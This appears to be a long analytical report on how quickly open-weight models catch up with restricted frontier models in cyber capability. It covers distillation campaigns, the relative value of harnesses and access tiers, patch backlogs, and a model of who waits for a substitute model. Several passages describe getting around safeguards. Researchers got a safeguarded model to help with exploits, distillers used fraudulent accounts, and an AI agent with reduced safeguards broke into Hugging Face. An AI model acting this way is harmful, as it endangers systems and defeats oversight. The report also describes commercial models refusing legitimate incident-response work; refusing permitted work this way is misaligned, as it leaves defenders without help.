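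Based on the results so far, 4.7 months is a reasonable estimate of the lag for finding flaws and for writing exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine, but not for carrying out complete attacks. Even this narrower result came sooner than Anthropic expected in June, when it said other companies would need at least six more months to develop Mythos-class models of any kind.

### Which way the estimates are biased

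Open-weight models can look closer to the frontier than they are because developers tune them to well-known public tests, or because the tests' answers end up in their training data. CAISI's two programming tests suggest that this affects the comparison. GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.2 by about six percentage points on the public SWE-bench Verified, but by 36 on the private PortBench. Public tests also tend to be easier, which squeezes the scores together near the top. Converting the scores to odds removes some of that effect, but the gap is still much larger on the private test, where GPT-5.5's odds of success were five times those of GLM-5.2, compared with 1.4 times on the public test. The two tests cover different kinds of programming, so tuning may not explain all of the difference.

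Irregular found more direct evidence of memorisation in GLM-5.3. The Straits Times reports that the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers had told it not to, and reached correct answers that way. A model that relies on memorised flaws may find far fewer in code that was not in its training data. Closed models may do this too, so memorisation distorts the measured lag only if it helps open-weight models more.

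Although some outside tests make GLM-5.3 look weaker, it ranked second on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software projects, behind Claude Fable 5, according to KrASIA. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, says that researchers he knew were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release, partly because it was fast. Their continued use suggests that GLM-5.2 is useful in practice, though a fast model can be useful without being the most capable.

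All the lags here start when a closed model became public, so they leave out any time its developer had it before release. Like tuning, this makes the estimated lags too short. The omission hardly matters to a defender, since attackers could not use the unreleased model either, but it understates how far Z.ai is behind Anthropic as a developer.

Other problems make open-weight models look weaker than they are. A model's score depends on the harness, the instructions and the number of tokens it may use. Adjusting these to get the best out of a model is called elicitation. AISI did not try to optimise its setup for open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimates them. CAISI used a special instruction from Z.ai for its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

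The token limit can matter far more than the instructions. The Decoder reports that raising it from two million to ten million lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's hacking horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At Lyptus's doubling time, the frontier takes ten months to gain that much. If an open-weight model benefited as much, an attacker could make up for a lag of several months by letting it work longer, and could easily afford this at DeepSeek's prices. However, the measurement comes from a closed model, and AISI saw no change in its matches when it raised the limit on short exercises.

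Hosting can also affect test scores. The developer of a closed model runs it on machines set up for it, but testers often have to run an open-weight model themselves or rent it from another company, and a setup mistake can lower its scores. To guard against this, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in the same compressed form that Z.ai appears to use for its own customers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results. With Kimi K3, hosting restricted which tests UK AISI and CAISI could run, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

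These errors do not simply cancel out. Tuning and memorisation probably matter most for scores that developers report on public tests, while elicitation probably matters most for long tasks where extra tokens help. An open-weight model's score also comes to understate what the model can do, because it is measured in the model's first weeks, and people who have the weights can go on improving the harness and retraining the model for years.

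The government tests also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as filters, to measure the models' maximum capability. An attacker without vetted access would face those safeguards. GLM-5.2, which is open-weight, refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks on which CAISI tested its safeguards. An open-weight model can therefore be the most useful one for such an attacker, even when it is months behind the closed frontier in ability.

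### Other fields, including biology

How far open-weight models lag in hacking is weak evidence of how far they lag in other fields. Between 2025 and 2026, AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, while Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general capabilities rose slightly. Epoch AI also tests how well models understand photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on this test of visual and spatial reasoning rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

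Tests based on school and university mathematics competitions have become too easy to show any lag. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on CAISI's questions from the 2025 Stanford Math Tournament, and Mythos Preview scored 95.0%. That difference is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is better at mathematics.

An estimate of the gap would be more valuable for biology than for any other field except hacking, but there is no good one. GLM-5.2's science scores in CAISI's table are close to Mythos Preview's. It was within two points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and further behind on the olympiad problems of FrontierScience. But a model can answer such questions without being able to guide someone through dangerous laboratory work, where much depends on working out why an experiment failed.

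CAISI did ask GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but only to test its safeguards. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not score whether the answers were correct, so the test does not show whether GLM-5.2's detailed answers would be useful to someone who followed them.

AISI says that its hacking results support no conclusions about other capabilities. Matching Mythos Preview would also mean something different in biology, because Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophe from that model's biological and chemical abilities to be low even under a general release. The relevant lag in biology would start with the first closed model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon. Using the four to seven months from hacking to estimate that lag would be a guess.

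## By what routes does a capability spread?

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview at finding flaws less than five months after Anthropic announced that model, although Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Z.ai could have reached that level in several ways. Training a model to a fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper. A developer can also train on a stronger model's answers, surround its own model with better software, read what other developers publish, or hire their staff. Only some of these routes require access to the stronger model, so restricting it does not block them all.

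### Falling cost

Training costs fall because researchers find better methods and chipmakers sell more computing power per dollar. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two examples. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard set of photographs cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a nearly fourfold drop each year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a drop of just over threefold each year.

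Chips contribute the smaller part. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year, while better methods cut the computing needed to about a third. If methods become g times as efficient each year, then:

cost after t years = cost today / g^t

The table shows what this means for a training run that costs 100 today, at four published estimates of g. It doesn't account for chips getting cheaper, which would lower the six-month figures by about another eighth.

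| Efficiency gain per year | Cost after 6 months | After 1 year | Time to fall to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 58 | 33 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 41 | 17 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 25 | 6 | 10 months |
| 60 times | 13 | 2 | 7 months |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* gives the lowest estimate. It measures how well models from 2012 to 2023 predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the sixfold estimate, which is based on benchmark scores and leaves out models that learned from a stronger one. The two highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Its author took models from 2023 to 2025, found the least computing power that any model had needed to reach each of about a dozen scores, and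 fitted a line to each series. The median line gives 16-fold a year and a weighted average gives 60-fold.

The estimates differ partly because they include different things. The one based on text prediction leaves out the later stages of training, which produced the reasoning models of recent years, so threefold is probably too low for 2026. MIRI's figures include models that learned from stronger ones, so they count savings from copying as well as from better methods. They also start from whichever model reached a score first, and its developer may have used far more compute than it needed to. Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* made this objection about xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. When the author left both out, the 60 fell to 44 and the 16 did not change. Another commenter objected that developers increasingly tune models to popular tests,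 which makes a model trained with little compute look as capable as one trained with much more.

These estimates are all uncertain. MIRI's results for individual scores range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, because each trend line is based on only a handful of models. The Rosetta Stone estimate depends on how much extra computing power improves capability, and the researchers had enough data to estimate this for only three families of Meta's Llama models. Two imply gains of about four- and fivefold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's author expects twentyfold, with an interval from 2 to 200.

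Small developers may not get the full benefit of better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed about an eighth as much computing power to reach a modest target and a 29th as much to reach a harder one. Some methods therefore save the most computing power for developers that already train large models. But the experiments were tiny by current standards, and Epoch AI points out that the paper extrapolates its results across five orders of magnitude.

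Even if the cost of training a model to a given capability falls tenfold a year, it is still 41% of the original after 4.7 months, the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. To match Mythos Preview through falling cost alone, Z.ai would have needed about that share of Anthropic's training budget, or a little under a quarter if Anthropic had finished training three months before the announcement. Outsiders can't tell whether Z.ai had that much. If it had far less, then Z.ai was unusually efficient, it had help from another route, or GLM-5.3 matches less of Mythos Preview than its scores suggest.

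### Why the leaders stay ahead anyway

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling cost. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance takes less investment over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a fixed investment buys more performance over time, and the biggest investors benefit too.

Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a training run, a follower spends $100 million, and methods become ten times as efficient each year. A year later, $100 million buys the follower the model that cost the leader $1 billion. The leader's next $1 billion buys a model that would have cost $10 billion a year earlier. The follower has reached last year's frontier but is as far behind the leader as before.

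Leaders have also raised their spending faster than everyone else. If the leader in this example triples its budget each year while the follower doubles its own, the gap in spending widens from tenfold to fifteenfold in a year. But because the follower's budget is also growing, it reaches the leader's original level in about nine months instead of twelve. Defenders can therefore have less time to prepare even as the leading developers pull away.

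The leaders' advantage matters less where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues cite software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and has had little room to improve since. Breaking into a particular unpatched computer is similar, because once a model can get in, a better model adds little. The stronger model is more useful in defence, where it can find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues proposed this defensive use well before Project Glasswing, but warned that in biotechnology an attacker might still have the advantage over a defender with a better model.

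### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many tasks, records its answers and, if possible, its reasoning, and trains the student to imitate them. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts or write practice tasks for it. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the original training compute. BERT was tiny compared with current frontier models, so these figures are weak evidence of how much compute distillation saves today.

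Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and researchers openly publish work that uses other companies' models. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* relays a Reuters investigation of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to train an Alibaba model. The dispute is about companies that collect a competitor's answers on a far larger scale, in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

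In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. By October the company had named seven developers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than 23 million to Moonshot, 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek, and 3.4 million in June and July to Z.ai.

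OpenAI has made similar accusations. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, Ruberry (2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation in September. *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (IBTimes UK) reports that OpenAI had linked the activity to more than 15,000 users and traced a core group to people connected with Moonshot.

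The US government has taken the companies' side. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). In September US agencies accused six Chinese companies in an advisory, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

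Anthropic's February account is fairly specific about its evidence. The company says it matched internet addresses, payment methods and details of the requests, and traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. When it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, almost half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. But Anthropic has not published these records. It also has a stake in the accusations, because it competes with the companies it accuses and cites distillation in arguing for chip export limits it already supported. The evidence that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their latest models on GPT-6 Astra is even weaker. The claim comes from anonymous sources, and IBTimes UK notes that no published logs or training data support it.

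The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, though Moonshot has at some point denied developing its models this way. Alibaba did not answer questions from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper's article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who says distillation is a common technique and the accusations aim to hold China back. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, one of the seven companies Anthropic later named. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that the technique is ordinary, but that they were willing to act on proven theft. People in the Chinese industry told Reuters that better algorithms and model designs explain part of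 the progress. That could be true even if every accusation is accurate, since a company can both copy and do good research.

Kratsios's memo, as quoted by Asia Times, says that models from such campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The next day, Lebovic (2026) published a counterexample in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*. He had tested models on ten break-in scenarios based on flaws his own team had found, including one that allowed an account takeover at a large American bank. The flaws were not public, so a model could not have memorised them. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, from which it was allegedly distilled. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, also allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, regularly did better too.

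Ten scenarios are not many, and the British and American government testers later placed even the newer GLM-5.2 only about level with Opus 4.6. Lebovic also found that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were still ahead of GLM-5.1. But a student model need not stay below its teacher, because it can learn from several teachers and then practise on tasks where a computer checks the result. GLM-5.1 may also have learned less from Opus 4.6 than its accusers think.

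Distillation works less directly on a restricted model, because the student's developer needs the teacher's answers. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba targeted Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which were on general release. Infobae reports that Z.ai first targeted the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable, found its defences harder to get past, and turned to Opus 4.6. Z.ai also allegedly extracted reasoning from Opus 4.8.

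If that is right, Z.ai probably did not copy GLM-5.3's skill at writing exploits from Claude. Opus 4.6 had almost none of that skill, and Opus 4.8 scored 38% on ExploitBench in CAISI's test, compared with the 54% Z.ai reports for GLM-5.3. Distillation could still have supplied much of the general coding ability that the skill seems to develop from. A developer can therefore withhold its best hacking model from copyists and still help them build an equally capable one sooner by selling its ordinary coding model.

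How much distillation contributes is unknown. The number of exchanges indicates how much effort went into a campaign, but not how much the student model learned, since a few thousand well-chosen answers may teach more than millions of repetitive ones. To find out, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the distilled answers and compare the results. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. On the public evidence, distillation could have cut the lag by a month or accounted for most of the catching up.

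### Better harnesses

People can also get more out of a model they already have by improving its harness. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, two security companies tried to reproduce its showcase findings with other models (The Decoder, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*).

AISLE, which runs its own AI-assisted search for bugs in open-source software, gave eight models the piece of code that contained a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight found the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI that costs 11 cents per million tokens. AISLE says the models also proposed workable ways to exploit it, though proposing an exploit is easier than building one that runs. Results for the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw varied much more. The larger GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole published attack in a single run and suggested nearly the same fix as OpenBSD's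 developers. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, judged the OpenBSD code sound.

Vidoc Security used two closed models on general release, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with the freely available harness OpenCode. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 found it in none. In every run, both models found a flaw in how the cryptography library Botan checks certificates. The cost was under $30 per file.

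One objection to AISLE's test is that AISLE had already told the models where to look, when most of the work in finding a flaw is searching a huge program for the few lines that matter. AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, later added a result that strengthens this objection. When he gave the models the repaired FreeBSD code, only GPT-OSS-120b reliably recognised it as safe. Qwen3 32B did so some of the time, and GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a flaw every time.

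A model that labels all code unsafe will never miss a flaw, but it is useless on its own. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, it would flag all ten and raise 9,990 false alarms. Even a model that correctly clears 95% of the sound functions would raise about 500 false alarms, which a person or another tool would have to sort from the real flaws.

Fort replies that the sorting is the harness's job, since it can try to trigger each suspected flaw and discard those it can't trigger. He thinks cheap models scanning everything will find more flaws than a single excellent model that has to choose where to look. AISLE builds such a system, so it has an interest in this view. Its better evidence is its own record. It says it has reported 15 flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL and five in curl since mid-2025, and nobody could have pointed its models to those flaws in advance.

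The tests make it plausible that a good harness around a weaker model could do much of the work of finding flaws. They provide much weaker evidence about exploiting those flaws, and neither company rules out that Mythos Preview still had an advantage there. But a harness is ordinary software and spreads as easily as any other program. One improvement can help everyone who has already downloaded a suitable model, without a new model release for defenders to notice.

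### Publication, job changes and knowing that it can be done

Frontier developers used to explain how they built their models. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training methods in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They conclude that advances in efficiency now reach other developers through leaks, independent discovery and, above all, employees who change companies. This conclusion rests on their impression of the industry rather than on measurement, but it is plausible because researchers who change jobs remember which experiments failed, even if they take no files with them.

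Whether secrecy slows followers much depends on where the gains come from, and researchers disagree about that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured gain to two changes, the transformer and the discovery that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. Both have been public for years, so if they matter most, followers already have the methods and mainly lack computing power. The other explanation is better training data, which companies spend billions on and rarely share. In that case secrecy protects the leaders more, and distillation becomes more valuable because a strong model's answers substitute for data the follower doesn't have. Epoch AI thinks both explanations are partly right.

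Knowing that something is possible also helps followers. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* calls this a proof-of-concept effect. Suppose a project costs $200 million, would be worth $1 billion if it worked, and seems to have a 10% chance of working. Its expected value is $100 million, so a sensible company turns it down. If a competitor then shows it can be done and the estimated chance rises to 60%, the expected value rises to $600 million and the company goes ahead.

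Anthropic gave its competitors information of this kind in April, when it published Mythos Preview's exploit results and said that the skill had not needed special training. This was too late to explain GPT-5.5, but it could have influenced developers who released models months later. A developer that withholds a model still spreads this knowledge if it describes what the model can do. Saying nothing about the model would prevent that, but then defenders would not know what to prepare for.

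### Resold access and theft

Some people get access to a model without its developer's permission and without building anything themselves. Anthropic's February post describes commercial services that resell access to Claude and other frontier models through large networks of false accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests, which made both harder to spot. When Anthropic bans an account, the service replaces it. The safeguards built into the developer's service still apply to buyers, who lose access if the developer shuts the network down. This route lets more people use a closed model but does not produce an unrestricted successor. The resellers Anthropic describes sold access to models that any approved customer could buy. To resell a restricted model, they would need an account at one of the vetted organisations.

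Someone who stole a model's weights would have the model itself and could remove its refusals. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves, though they don't describe an actual theft. A thief who wanted to use a frontier model for attacks would have good reason to keep it private. Estimates of the lag compare public release dates, so they would miss such a theft.

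## What does restricting access achieve?

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders less than five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 appeared. The restriction may still have been worthwhile if defenders repaired enough software in that time, or if it kept the model's abilities from attackers who had no other way to get them. The available figures on repairs are disappointing: Anthropic's programme has found flaws far faster than anyone has fixed them. Nobody has measured the effect on attackers.

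### From a list of partners to tiers of access

Project Glasswing started with about 50 organisations. Anthropic also donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. Others were still seeking access, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying for it.

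A week later Anthropic began offering one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. On Fable, smaller AI models called classifiers check users' requests and the model's answers. If they detect certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic says more than 95% of sessions are unaffected, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. In Anthropic's own hacking tests, Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5 did far better. The restrictions therefore leave ordinary customers with about as much hacking ability as Opus 4.8 provides.

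Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets past them usually gains nothing dangerous. Anthropic made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Security professionals bear much of the burden, because their ordinary requests look like an attacker's.

In August Anthropic found a way to widen access to Mythos 5 without letting more people prompt it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and give the user only a specific result, such as a proposed patch. A company can have its own code scanned this way but cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. On 6 October it introduced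 three access tiers that security teams can apply for, and said it would move existing Glasswing members into one of them, Specialized Access.

OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, gives vetted users models with looser safeguards against hacking. Axios noted in June that the company was already vetting security researchers and organisations. Restrictions of this kind are tightest while a model is new and loosen when a stronger one replaces it, as OpenAI's wider release of GPT-5.6 Cyber in November showed.

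### The export-control order

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that such controls can also bind companies that have built the model into their own software.

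The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order denied attackers only what they could get elsewhere. But this is Anthropic's account, and the government's letter did not give details of its concern.

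The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts ordinary programming more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

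Anthropic argued that the government's standard would halt nearly every new release, because no developer can prevent all narrow jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. The US government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Unlike a single company, a government can restrict several developers at once, but only those within its jurisdiction.

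### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic reported on 22 May that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software within about a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The report does not give how many flaws the partners fixed, but it includes signs of faster repair. Palo Alto Networks, for example, included more than five times as many patches as usual in its latest release.

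The record for open-source software is much more detailed. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of what Mythos Preview and its other models have found there. The table shows how far these findings had progressed by 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
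| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched the flaw | 629 |
| Users installed the patch | no figure |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, or fewer than one in 60 of everything the models had flagged. Of the reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without outside review and may include false alarms. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the findings that outside firms had confirmed, and had apparently not yet reported the other 4,100 or so.

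The backlog of reports awaiting patches is growing. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the figures for the security company VulnCheck around the beginning of September, just after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Maintainers had received about 2,500 reports by then, and Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches. Over the next two months, the number of reports doubled, but maintainers added only 208 patches. At that pace, they would need about three and a half years to clear the existing backlog.

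That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic says it misses some patches because maintainers do not always announce them, and many of the reports are recent. Some unpatched findings also matter less than the totals suggest. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a group of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% of them that severe. Anthropic's outside reviewers made a smaller cut in May, upholding 62.4% of the serious ratings they checked.

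Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the reviewed findings are real. He points to curl, whose maintainers received five findings and confirmed one as a vulnerability. One project is a small sample, but Anthropic's definition of "real" is generous. It includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix because, for example, an attacker could rarely reach them. Garrity counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, but the dashboard lists 629. Nobody has publicly explained the difference, so 629 is best treated as Anthropic's claim.

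The security expert Bruce Schneier objects more broadly, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic asks people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It does publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding that it reports or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check that it has not altered the details. A fingerprint shows that Anthropic had written something down by a certain date, but not that the flaw was real or serious.

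Most of the delay comes from work that people have to do. Researchers have to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report, and then a maintainer has to design a fix that doesn't break anything else. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that repair their own code patch it much faster. In three weeks, users of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a generally available model. Better access to Mythos Preview would have been little help to volunteers who already had more reports than they could read.

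A patch protects users only once it is installed. Anthropic counts a flaw it reported as patched once a fix has landed, whether or not anyone has installed it. Firefox is close to the best case because the browser updates itself and one organisation, Mozilla, finds the flaws, fixes them and distributes the fixes. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws with the help of Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier, and the fixes probably reached most users quickly.

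Linux is harder to patch. A fix to its kernel has to pass through the companies that package Linux or build it into devices, and then the owner has to install it and usually restart the machine. GPT-6 Cyber helped write exploits for 948 kernel flaws, 360 of which were not new, and an exploit for an old flaw still works on every machine whose owner hasn't updated it. OpenAI's totals for Linux and Firefox count the flaws the model found or exploited, not how many machines are now safe.

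Patches also give attackers information, as Epoch AI's Firefox exploits showed. If a programme like Glasswing produces many fixes and users install them slowly, anyone with an open-weight model that can read the fixes gains new opportunities to attack.

### Whom a restriction leaves out

Glasswing had about 200 members in June, while Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 open-source projects by November. Most people who defend software were never going to be members. They benefit when a member fixes something they use, but they cannot use the restricted model to search their own systems for flaws unless they get one of the newer forms of access.

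Safeguards can also hinder defenders in an emergency. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a case from July, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. The response team tried to use commercial AI models to sort through more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the job by running the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence private. This is one incident, and nobody has tested how often such refusals happen or how quickly a company could have made an exception.

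The attack exposed another limit of restricting access, because OpenAI traced it mainly to an internal research model that it was testing with reduced safeguards. Keeping outsiders from using a model does not contain what the model does when its developer runs it.

Restricting one model also doesn't stop rivals from releasing their own, and the general release of GPT-5.5 soon ended much of the partners' exclusive advantage in finding flaws. Anthropic could at least shut down Fable 5 on the day of the government's order. Z.ai could not have shut down GLM-5.3 once its weights were public.

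### A model of who waits

Commey's paper presents a mathematical model of who waits, with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal a restricted model, distil it or wait for a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers use what is easy to get. Defenders are scattered maintainers and organisations. The developer can keep control of the model, give chosen defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish them at once with safeguards, or publish them with hardly any.

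While the developer keeps control, adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. The chance that a member of either group has one by time t is:

P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

Here λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes, and 1/λ is its average wait in years. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 13 and 17 months on average. After a year, the chance of having a substitute is 61% for an adversary and 50% for a defender.

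If adversaries find substitutes for a restricted model faster than defenders do, restriction gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders get. Publishing the weights would help only those who do not yet have a substitute, so after a year it would raise an adversary's chance of access by 39 percentage points and a defender's by 50. Defenders' larger gain may favour publishing, but opportunistic attackers, who have almost no substitutes, would gain nearly the whole capability. The balance also shifts against publishing if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

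The case for control weakens as adversaries find substitutes faster. In a simplified version of the model, Commey shows that there can be a threshold speed above which publication is better, and that this threshold is usually lower when many independent defenders do useful work. There is no threshold if opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are bad enough that control is better however fast adversaries are, or if the benefits of open access are large enough that publication is better even when adversaries are slow.

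For a head start, what matters is whether defenders deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes. The chance of that is:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In this formula, λ is the adversaries' rate, μ is the rate at which chosen defenders finish deploying protection, and τ is the length of the window in years. The first row of the table is Commey's own example. The other two rows apply the formula to the 4.7 months that defenders had before GLM-5.3's weights appeared.

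| Defenders' average time to deploy | Adversaries' average wait | Window | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11% |
| 4.8 months (baseline) | 12.6 months (baseline) | 4.7 months | 54% |
| 2 years | 12.6 months (baseline) | 4.7 months | 15% |

In Commey's example, even an endless window would succeed only one time in nine, because adversaries are much faster than defenders. The other rows show how much depends on deployment speed. The baseline figure may suit a browser maker that updates its users automatically, but open-source maintainers have been patching so slowly that the last row seems to fit them better.

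At Commey's baseline values, a head start of 1.7 years gives the best balance of benefits and harms, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. Permanent control comes third. He does not recommend that length of head start, because it is close to the two-year maximum he imposed and the inputs are illustrative. He also tests 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Publication with safeguards is best in 44% of them, a head start in 31%, control in 18% and publication with minimal safeguards in 7%. These shares are not probabilities. Control's share falls to 8% with narrower input ranges and rises to 32% with wider ones, so someone could make control look better or worse by choosing the ranges.

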